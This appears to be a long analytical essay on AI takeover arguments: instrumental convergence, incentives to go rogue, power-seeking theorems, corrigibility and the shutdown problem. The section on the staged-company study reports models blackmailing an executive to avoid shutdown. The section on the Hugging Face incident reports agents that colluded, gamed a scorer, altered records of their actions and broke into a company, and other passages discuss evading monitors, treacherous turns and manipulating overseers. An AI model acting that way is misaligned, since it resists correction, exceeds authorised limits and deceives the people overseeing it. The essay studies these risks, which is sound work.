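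The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence that only wanted to calculate pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is much less clear now that developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then reward them for being helpful. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly mentions in *Instrumental Divergence* that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. The thesis implies that we can't assume a superintelligence will be kind just because it is intelligent, but it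 doesn't show that a superintelligence will be unkind.

### Why different goals could lead to similar plans

Bostrom's second argument is about means:

1. Some things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
3. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

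He gives five examples. One is self-preservation, as with the invoice-sorting agent, which had a reason to guard its off-switch even though it didn't value its own life. The others are keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. In short, he claims that power helps with most goals.

Keeping its goals may be even more basic than survival for a program, since it can accept being deleted if an exact copy will pursue the same goals. As Yudkowsky argued about advanced minds, changing an agent's preferences would tend to frustrate the ones it has now. There are exceptions here too. An agent that nobody trusts might deliberately adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others inspect its code, so that it can make better deals.

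Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this part of the thesis. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to its ends, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring as a prediction about an agent that picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Such an agent still wants paperclips when it decides whether to let a programmer change its goal, and it can foresee that the change would lead to fewer of them.

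Even an agent with modest goals could have a use for more resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the AI would keep going as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Similarly, an AI that cared only about one planet could use the rest of the galaxy for computers and defences, especially if it only had to provide the resources for one self-replicating spacecraft.

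Bostrom acknowledges that these examples assume the agent can get resources easily and without competition. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may have no opportunity to expand, and he thought that nobody fully understood how the presence of other superintelligences would change these incentives. He also doesn't claim that more intelligence is always worth having. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

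If the thesis is true of a superintelligence without serious rivals, even a goal that seems harmless is dangerous. An AI whose goal was to compute digits of pi would have a reason to turn as much matter as possible into computers and to remove anyone who might switch it off. It could also cooperate with people for years because cooperation produced the most digits, then turn on them once it expected to compute more without them. Bostrom therefore warns against relying on an AI's good behaviour when that behaviour is only a means to some other goal.

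### Which goals would make the event go well?

Bostrom's warning suggests that a superintelligence should value something good for its own sake. His examples are human welfare, moral goodness and any other complex purpose its designers want it to serve. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is that a superintelligence should do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. This is meant to avoid making the designers' mistakes permanent.

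Carlsmith thinks alignment theorists have paid too much attention to goals good enough to trust with any amount of power. People don't meet that standard, but they live together fairly well because they have some decent motives and few opportunities to get away with serious crimes. An AI with imperfect goals might likewise behave well while its opportunities are limited. But a flaw too small to notice in a weak agent could be disastrous in a strong one.

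*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines in detail a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that shows how this can happen. The model, called the "Bit Universe", consists of regions filled with bits. Each bit represents a resource that is unused (1), spent (0) or ruined (X). The agent can turn a 1 into an X to get a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It weights each region by how much it cares about that region, and tries to maximize the weighted total of 1s.

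Suppose people live in a region with 1,000 1s, and another region contains 1,000 0s. The agent should care about both equally, but by mistake it gives the human region a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 1. Each resource (a 1) it moves out of the human region then raises its weighted total by 0.1, so it moves as many as it can. With this same mistake, people lose 1% of what they have if the agent can reach only ten resources, but they lose everything if it can reach all 1,000, which raises the agent's total from 900 to 1,000.

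Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights, so they could give the human region a high one, and the agent would then bring resources into it. They could also make the agent averse to risk, or forbid certain actions whatever the benefit. He also suggests having the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by γ². An action with a value of 1,000 and a γ of 0.1 would then count for 10.

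Any of these would prevent the disaster in the Bit Universe, but it is less clear whether they would work on a real AI. A high weight on the human region would make the agent fill it with 1s, which might not be what the people there want, and multiplying by γ² only helps if the agent estimates γ honestly and accurately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are too complicated for a powerful agent with independent goals to satisfy by accident. Thorstad objects, fairly it seems, that this claim goes well beyond what their theorems show.

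### What must be true of an AI that goes rogue

An AI with a bad goal may still never try to seize power. Carlsmith's six-premise argument from 2021 was rather vague about when an AI would find this worthwhile. His February 2025 essay set out much more precisely the conditions for rogue behaviour, which means seeking or keeping power in ways that the AI's developers and users didn't intend.

Four of the conditions are about agency:

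1. The AI can search for plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out.
2. Planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
3. The AI is coherent enough to finish what it starts. People often fail this condition, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day.
4. The plans it considers include a rogue one.

An AI can fail the last condition even if it understands power very well. Somebody who goes out to get coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to secure it, and would immediately reject the idea. Failing to consider the plan adds little protection in this case, because the person would reject it anyway. Carlsmith's other example is a sociopath who would gladly rob his elderly neighbour but has never thought of it. An AI in this position is safe only until it thinks of seizing power.

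The next two conditions are about motivation. The AI must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, because power is useful for producing outcomes. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to get power and use it. If a programming task has to be finished in ten minutes, breaking into other computers for more processing power may take too long to help.

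Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet most of these conditions by default, because companies are trying to build them that way. An assistant that can run an experiment or manage a business has to plan, follow its plans and care about results. The case is weaker for the condition about time, since few customers need an AI that cares about the next thousand years. But some want help managing a retirement fund or growing a company over five years. An AI could also develop a long horizon by accident, for instance if it interpreted "avoid harm" to include harm in the distant future.

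### Is going rogue worth it?

The remaining conditions concern incentives, and Carlsmith thinks people have neglected them. He illustrates them with an employee who is considering stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to move abroad and live under a false name. Whether she tries depends on five things:

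- How satisfied she is with her best honest option, which is to keep doing her job.
- Her ambition, or how much she wants $10 million if she has to spend it as a fugitive.
- Her inhibition, or how much she dislikes the lying and stealing that the plan requires.
- How much she wants to avoid failing, particularly if failing means prison.
- Her chance of success.

The same five factors apply to an AI that compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue one. Carlsmith doesn't reduce them to a formula, but a simplified version shows how they interact. The agent goes rogue if

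*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *c* > *N*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *S* is the value to the agent of succeeding, *F* is the value of trying and failing, *c* is the value it loses by doing things it has inhibitions about, and *N* is the value of its best non-rogue option. The formula subtracts *c* whether or not the attempt succeeds. It also assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh any inhibition, although some agents might refuse to do certain things however much they would gain.

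If *S* is 100, *F* is −50, *c* is 10 and *N* is 40, the left side is 150*p* − 60, which is more than 40 only if *p* is above 2/3. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Chance of success the agent needs |
|---|---|
| None | More than 67% |
| A better non-rogue option (*N* = 80) | More than 93% |
| A worse penalty for failure (*F* = −200) | More than 83% |
| Stronger inhibitions (*c* = 40) | More than 87% |
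| Less to gain from power (*S* = 60) | More than 91% |
| A non-rogue option almost as good as power (*N* = 95) | No chance is high enough |

Developers can therefore help make an AI behave even if they can't make its goals perfect. They can change what it wants, which Carlsmith calls "motivation control", and what it can do, which he calls "option control". Societies prevent theft in both ways, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by fitting locks. Since both affect how seizing power compares with behaving, from the AI's point of view, moderately good values and moderately good security might be enough together when neither would be enough alone.

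### Why the classic argument assumes overwhelming power

When the AI is very powerful, *p* approaches 1, so the penalty for failure drops out and the condition becomes *S* − *c* > *N*. If the AI also has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't cover. For example, an AI with an inhibition against killing might design another system to do the killing. Then *c* falls towards zero and the condition becomes *S* > *N*, which means the AI goes rogue if it prefers ruling the world, even slightly, to its best alternative.

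Carlsmith thinks Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others usually have this situation in mind when they say that almost any goal would lead an AI to take over. The situation requires something slightly stronger than a decisive strategic advantage, because takeover has to be easy and possible by many routes.

Bostrom's story of the single paperclip shows how much the argument depends on this. In it, an AI only has to make one paperclip, but takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose a paperclip is worth 100 to the AI and it is already 99.9% sure that it has made one, so *N* is 99.9. If it takes over, *S* is 100. If it tries and fails, people destroy the paperclip and *F* is 0. Even with no inhibitions, the AI needs more than a 99.9% chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile. Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an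 earlier version of his analysis, that a 1% risk of failure would make the plan unattractive.

An agent that is likely to succeed at seizing power might still decide against it because of what it would have to do to succeed. Somebody might like to rule a peaceful, prosperous kingdom, but not if he had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. Carlsmith also imagines a person who wants to make a paperclip and spend the week with his family. Taking over the world would make him slightly more certain of making the paperclip, but it would keep him away from home for a month. To rule out such cases, the argument has to assume an AI so powerful that it can take over without giving up anything else it wants.

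One commenter on the earlier version thinks that lawful alternatives would usually be better than takeover, even for an AI that shares none of humanity's values. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its work and buy an enormous number of them, while war is wasteful and risky. As an AI gets stronger, it can also expect better terms from peaceful trade, so in the formula *N* rises along with *p*. The commenter adds that people already live among others who don't fully share their values and could overpower them, yet this rarely leads to violent attempts to control everything.

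Another commenter expects *N* to be close to zero for an AI that shares no values with people, and suspects that it would choose plans that looked harmless but shifted power towards itself. A third points out that a takeover needn't be violent or even illegal. AIs might spread an ideology that persuaded people to hand over control, or lobby for laws that let factories overheat the oceans. The commenter who defended lawful alternatives accepted that the argument didn't cover peaceful takeovers. It is still a good argument against expecting a moderately powerful AI to start a war.

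Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have overwhelming power if AI improved very quickly. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help guard it. He is less optimistic about avoiding what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people keep control only if they successfully restrict their AIs or if the AIs choose not to take control when they have a real chance to. An AI that would escape and take over if one security system failed puts humanity in this condition even while that system works.

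### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to establish instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad argues that their theorems fall well short of what the argument for catastrophe requires, and begins by separating three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization.** Certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
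- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people rob banks, although most want some money. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people don't find the idea appealing.

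Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known theorems about power-seeking. They define an agent's power as its average ability to get future reward, given uncertainty about what it will find rewarding. They prove that states with more options give an agent more power for most ways of assigning rewards, and that the best policy usually keeps options open.

In a small example, an agent can either shut down or enter a room, where it can end up in either of two states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to these three endings, and four of them put the highest reward in the room. "Most" reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown, because only one of the three endings is shutdown.

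Thorstad answers with a puzzle he calls the Dreamland Problem. Developers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep in various ways but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten possible endings and the room has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents will go there and stay, which would give developers an easy way to make them safe. A sophisticated agent might ignore the differences between ways of counting sheep because they are so similar, but then counting endings doesn't predict what it will do about shutdown either.

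He also complains that the theorems include almost nothing about the people who design an AI. If a man can help an old lady across the road, insult her, rob her or murder her, most ways of shuffling his values among those actions would lead him to do something terrible, but nobody expects this of a man with ordinary morals. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* credits the philosopher Ben Garfinkel with a similar joke, that most cars work even though most arrangements of car parts don't.

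Turner and Prasad Tadepalli have suggested how the theorems might apply to real AI. Training with different rewards would probably give an AI different internal goals, and if most rewards favour power, most trained agents might seek it. Thorstad says this is speculation that goes well beyond what they proved. He is right, although the speculation isn't unreasonable. A developer can't easily tell whether an AI wants what its makers intended or has only learned to act as if it did, whereas a car manufacturer can test whether a car starts. Thorstad's argument makes the dispute about how well developers can control what an AI learns to want, which theorems about arbitrary rewards can't settle.

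Thorstad also describes a "wise fool problem". The theorems concern agents supposedly clever enough to overpower humanity, but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent only collects rewards from the states it visits. Existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements, so a superintelligence would surely understand why people object to losing control of their future. Defenders of orthogonality can accept this but say that an agent may understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad replies that somebody has to show that AIs will care so little, instead of building it into the model.

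### What random desires would lead to

Gallow grants Bostrom a great deal, including that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, will have desires and that we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out what Sia would probably do.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the claim that something would be useful from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he values his time more than the money, so he isn't trying to become one. Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that such costs would be trivial for Sia, a superintelligence, is already assuming something about her desires.

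In his model, a "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, and *D*(*W*) is how well a world *W* satisfies Sia's desires. She chooses the action *A* with the highest expected utility:

*EU*(*A*) = Σ *D*(*W*) × *P*ₐ(*W*)

*P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she does *A*, and Σ adds up the results for all the worlds. Gallow assigns each world's *D* at random, independently of the others and with the same average. As a result, if Sia has only two options, such as calculating pi or pausing to turn humanity into raw materials, she is equally likely to prefer either.

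With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. An unpredictable action's expected utility is an average over many random numbers, so it tends to be middling. An action with one certain result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow measures an action's predictability by the square root of the sum of its results' squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain result and 0.5 for four equally likely results. In one of his illustrations, Sia's probabilities of choosing the three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each.

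Gallow also finds that the agent is biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. Becoming more intelligent might make her future less predictable, because she wouldn't know what her more intelligent self would decide. In a reply to a critic, Gallow conceded that the preferences for more choices and for predictability can conflict, and that he had no idea which would be stronger in the case they were discussing. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

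The weakest part of this analysis is the assumption that Sia's desires about one world are independent of her desires about another. Real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that prefers eleven digits of pi to ten probably also prefers twelve to eleven, and a world with more computers will usually contain more digits. Once desires have this structure, resources may look much more useful than they do in Gallow's model. When critics objected to his probability distribution over desires, he asked which one he should use instead. His question is reasonable, because the right distribution would describe the desires that training produces, and nobody knows enough about those desires to specify it.

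Carlsmith largely accepts this kind of criticism. In a note to his earlier version, he lists Thorstad and Gallow among those who had already made similar points, and admits that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of passing over the details of an AI's trade-offs. But he thinks that an AI able to take over easily would still be extremely dangerous. If *p* is near 1 and *c* is near 0, a slight preference for power in one such AI is enough to make it dangerous, regardless of what most possible agents would want.

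### Blackmail in a staged company

Experiments can test some of this on real models. In the best-known study, published in June 2025 on "agentic misalignment", Anthropic gave AI models control of a fictional company's email account. In the main scenario, a model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and finds emails showing that he is having an affair. The researchers watched whether the model would threaten to expose him.

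The study tested 16 models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models blackmailed the executive when they faced replacement, even though their goals agreed with the company's. Some did so when their goals conflicted with the company's, even though they didn't face replacement. Telling the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

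The results show that models of that period could find and carry out a harmful plan to stay in operation, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately removed most of the better options. In terms of the formula, they made *N* very low and offered one rogue plan with a good chance of success. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail much more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being evaluated.

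Later models did far better in these scenarios. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in September 2025, described very little of this behaviour. But the model often recognised that it was in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, some of the bad behaviour returned. The improvement may be partly due to a real change in the model's inhibitions and partly due to the experiment becoming famous and easy to spot.

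### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did something similar outside a staged scenario. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of why they did it. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

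Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes that nobody noticed when designing the exercises. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and began looking for a general way to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got those answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR concluded instead that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

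This fits the instrumental convergence thesis quite well. Agents working on many different exercises pursued the same intermediate aims, including information, cooperation and ways to alter the records of their actions. None of them needed a final goal of harming Hugging Face. A comment on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by the investigator Ajeya Cotra, suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks.

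Carlsmith's incentive conditions help to explain why so many agents joined in. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it behaved properly, so *N* was about as low as it could be, and a failed attempt to cheat was hardly any worse. If *F* equals *N*, the inequality becomes *p*(*S* − *N*) > *c*. With *S* at 100, *N* at 0 and *c* at 5, an agent has an incentive to cheat if its chance of success is above 5%. Weak inhibitions matter a great deal in this situation, and the agents' seem to have been weak, since METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

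Some agents even risked failing their own exercise by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. This is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. One explanation is that several of them thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. They may also have come to treat the group's success as a goal, which would be more worrying because it would make agents more willing to cooperate against the people supervising them.

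METR reports, in the version published on LessWrong, that at least one agent refused to participate after it noticed that another agent had apparently uploaded harmful data to Hugging Face and judged this malicious. It had much the same opportunity as the others, so inhibition seems to have worked here as Carlsmith hopes it could. But one refusal among hundreds of participants also shows how unreliable that protection was.

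According to METR, the agents wanted to pass a test within a few days. This motive was much narrower than a desire for lasting power and did not require control over people. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will use unauthorised means to reach a goal than that they have the long-term goals Carlsmith's argument requires. Cotra calls it a major warning shot that might be the last.

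The evidence about motives is also incomplete. The records were so large that METR had to rely heavily on AI systems to analyse them, and it describes these systems as often unreliable. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote, although METR says it disclosed any omission that mattered to its conclusions. One reader on LessWrong objected that an investigation on these terms wasn't truly independent.

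It is also unclear how far the behaviour depended on the particular models. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and METR describes another of the models involved as a "highly-persistent" internal model. Persistence helps an agent finish long tasks, but it may also have led the model to keep looking for a workaround when it should have reported that the task was impossible. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents to find out which motives led to the behaviour and how training produced them.

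## Whether people can correct and stop the agent

An agent with bad goals does much less harm if people notice the problem early and can fix it. Their ability to do so depends on three outcome properties, which are whether the agent accepts correction, whether it stays within what people have authorised it to do, and whether its overseers can understand what it is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond what they were authorised to do, and investigators could only partly reconstruct why.

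Developers need both a working off-switch and the ability to tell what the agent is planning. Without that ability, they won't use the switch in time. Knowing the agent's plans does little to help them stop it if it has already disabled the switch.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have an incentive to resist. They list four minimum requirements:

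1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

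Meeting these requirements takes more than obedience. An agent that always stops when told to still fails the second requirement if it is good at persuading people not to tell it to stop. The calendar program that hid a copy of itself fails the fourth.

A goal-directed agent doesn't meet these requirements by default. It has a reason to guard its off-switch, as the invoice-sorting agent did, and to keep its present goal. So if programmers meant to give it the goal *U*\* but gave it *U* by mistake, it has an incentive to stop them from correcting the mistake, even if it realises what they intended. Soares and colleagues add that it might behave as if its goal were *U*\* until it is too powerful to correct, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

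An agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking the button would still benefit if its programmers believed that *U* was what they wanted, so it would look for the nearest strategy that the penalty didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it burning the bread. They want an agent that never has an incentive to deceive or obstruct people, because it seems unwise to run a search that would harm you if it succeeded, even if you expect it to fail.

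Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it keeps learning from people. Soares and colleagues give the deliberately simple example of an agent that has to find out what satisfies people internally and maximise it. It would try to learn whether opiates work better than stimulants, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The agent can revise its beliefs about drugs, but it doesn't question the rule it uses to form them, which is where the programmers made their mistake.

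The toaster comparison may set too high a standard if, as Carlsmith suggests, imperfect motives and imperfect security can together be enough. A penalty that removes most of the benefit of deception could be worth using on an agent of modest ability, but it becomes less reliable as the agent gets better at finding gaps in it.

### How much should shutdown be worth?

Soares and colleagues study the shutdown button as a small model of correction in general. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's normal goal applies. If they do, the agent gets a fixed reward *c* for shutting down and less for anything else, so it will then always shut down.

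The difficulty arises before anyone presses the shutdown button, because the agent's first action can affect whether someone does. A good design should give the agent no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The agent should also build only agents that shut down when the button is pressed, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 to it if nobody presses the button, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will. By sacrificing 5 units of work, it could reassure the programmers, which would lower the chance to 5%, or alarm them, which would raise it to 90%. Its expected values are:

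- Leave the programmers alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2*c*
- Reassure them: 0.95 × 95 + 0.05*c*
- Alarm them: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9*c*

| Reward for shutting down (*c*) | Leave them alone | Reassure them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | **92.75** | 54.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.25 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 110 | 97.75 | **144.5** |

The agent will spend resources to keep the button unpressed if *c* is too low, and to get somebody to press it if *c* is too high. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general and point out that an agent could be very dangerous if *c* is too high. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers would press it.

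In this example, any *c* between about 68 and 101 makes the agent leave the programmers alone. But the range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating people. If it loses 1 unit instead of 5 by reassuring or alarming them, *c* must be at least 94, and if it loses nothing, *c* must be exactly 100. A very persuasive agent would presumably lose little by manipulating people, so its designers would have almost no margin for error.

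The idea behind "utility indifference" is to set *c* equal to what the agent could get by carrying on. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires that the agent not want to prevent people from using the switch or cause them to use it, and that it want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. Matching the rewards helps with the first requirement but not the second. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone uses the switch loses nothing if a wire comes loose, so it has no reason to fix the wire or mention it. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their conditions.

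*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends the opposite approach of making the agent want to be shut down. If such an agent escaped its developers' control and got access to its own off-button, it would press the button and do no further harm. The main worry about this proposal is the alarming agent in the table, but Goldstein argues that this worry is less serious than it seems. Developers would still have to keep the agent away from the button to get any work out of it, and an agent in that position has the most to gain from frightening people into shutting it down.

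### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty also arises for agents that don't combine two goals in this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his analysis. An agent can leave the button alone, or make somebody more or less likely to press it. Each choice leads to a "lottery", meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers a lottery it could have with the button unpressed to one it could have after somebody pressed it, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed.

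The proof relies on six assumptions. One is a weak version of the independence axiom, which says roughly that mixing the same extra possibility into two options shouldn't change which one an agent prefers. Another is that the agent plans by backward induction, working out what it would do later before deciding what to do now.

An agent with no preference either way would be safe, so Thornley also asks how likely that is. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, emphasises his finding that two useful qualities make the problem worse:

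- **Discrimination.** A useful agent notices small differences between options. Suppose it is exactly indifferent between shutting down and sorting 1,000 invoices. It will then prefer sorting 1,001 invoices to shutting down, and a single extra invoice gives it a reason to interfere with the button.
- **Patience.** Suppose an agent expects to produce 10 units of value a year for ever, and counts each year as worth a fixed fraction *d* of the year before. Staying on is worth 10/(1 − *d*) to it. This is 20 if *d* is 0.5 but 1,000 if *d* is 0.99, so the patient agent would pay up to fifty times as much to avoid permanent shutdown.

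Critics can accept the proofs and still doubt that they establish much danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues argue only that agents would avoid shutdown, not that they would disempower humanity. Thornley's theorems don't show that either. An agent that sends a slightly misleading status report to stay on for another hour would satisfy his first theorem without causing a catastrophe. The theorems also concern how much an agent would give up to manipulate the button, and Thornley leaves open whether developers could make manipulation require a greater sacrifice than that.

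This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast. It is less reassuring about an advanced agent, because an agent that can cause a pivotal event will often be able to manipulate people with little effort and has much more to lose from being switched off.

Thornley uses the theorems mainly to find out which assumption a safe agent should violate. He proposes completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. For example, somebody who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't choose if the law firm adds £100 to its offer. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra money would make them choose law.

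Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather sort 1,001 invoices than 1,000 in a week, but it would have no preference between a week of sorting and a month of it, however many invoices it sorted in each. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to change how long it runs. The proposal avoids the delicate matching of rewards that utility indifference requires. But it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to repair a broken shutdown button, and it is an open question whether training can give a very capable agent such unusual preferences and keep them in place.

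### Making corrigibility the only goal

Both approaches start with an agent that has another goal and try to stop that goal from interfering with the button. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wants to remove the competing goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people, their "principals", to guide, correct and control the systems. Such a system would cure a disease only because its principals asked it to, and they could still change their minds.

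Harms argues in *0. CAST* that training an agent to be corrigible as one of several desirable qualities is probably a bad idea. The shutdown model suggests why. If an agent also cares about curing the disease for its own sake, accepting a correction could mean fewer cures, so it again has to compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping. An agent whose only goal is to be corrigible has no other goal to weigh against accepting the correction.

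Harms also hopes that developers who aim for a corrigible agent and narrowly miss could still correct it. The agent may help them find the flaw, and each correction would make the next one easier. This works only if the agent starts out corrigible enough to point out its own faults. Developers who instead aim for an agent with good values may get one that defends slightly wrong values against them.

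The most serious objection is that nobody has a precise account of the difference between empowering people and manipulating them. Suppose an agent tells its principal about a danger and she decides not to switch it off. If the facts were true and relevant, the agent has helped her make a better decision. But it also chose which facts to mention, in what order and when, so it may also have manipulated her. Harms himself considers manipulation the hardest part of the problem. The objection is particularly serious for his proposal because it relies on a single concept, so the agent has no other values that could offset a mistake about where that concept ends.

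There is also very little evidence about whether the proposal works. In October 2025, Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. An agent that empowers its principals would also empower bad ones, so the choice of principals is critical.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what people want failed to make the opiate-supplying agent corrigible, but it can help in the right conditions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot considering an action. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. It aims to do what the human wants but isn't sure what that is.

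Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because the human allows the action only if it is good.
- Deferring to a human who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = +4.6.

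The robot should defer even to the fallible human out of self-interest, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks about something it cares about. In this example, deferring is the best option unless the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time. Above that rate, the robot does better to switch itself off.

Certainty removes the incentive. If the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, acting gives it 10, but deferring gives it only 9 because the fallible human will wrongly stop it one time in ten. More generally, if the action has a probability *p* of gaining *g* and otherwise loses *l*, and the human errs with probability *e*, deferring is better than acting when

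(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*l* > *peg*

The left side is the expected loss that the human would prevent, and the right side is the expected gain that the human would mistakenly block. With the same stakes and a human who errs 10% of the time, the balance changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
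|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot begins to prefer acting without permission once its confidence reaches just under 95%. This is a problem because the robot is supposed to learn what people want, and the more it learns, the less it gains by deferring. That would be fine if its confidence were justified, since it would overrule people only when they were probably wrong. But a robot that was wrong about what people want could be just as confident, and its calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

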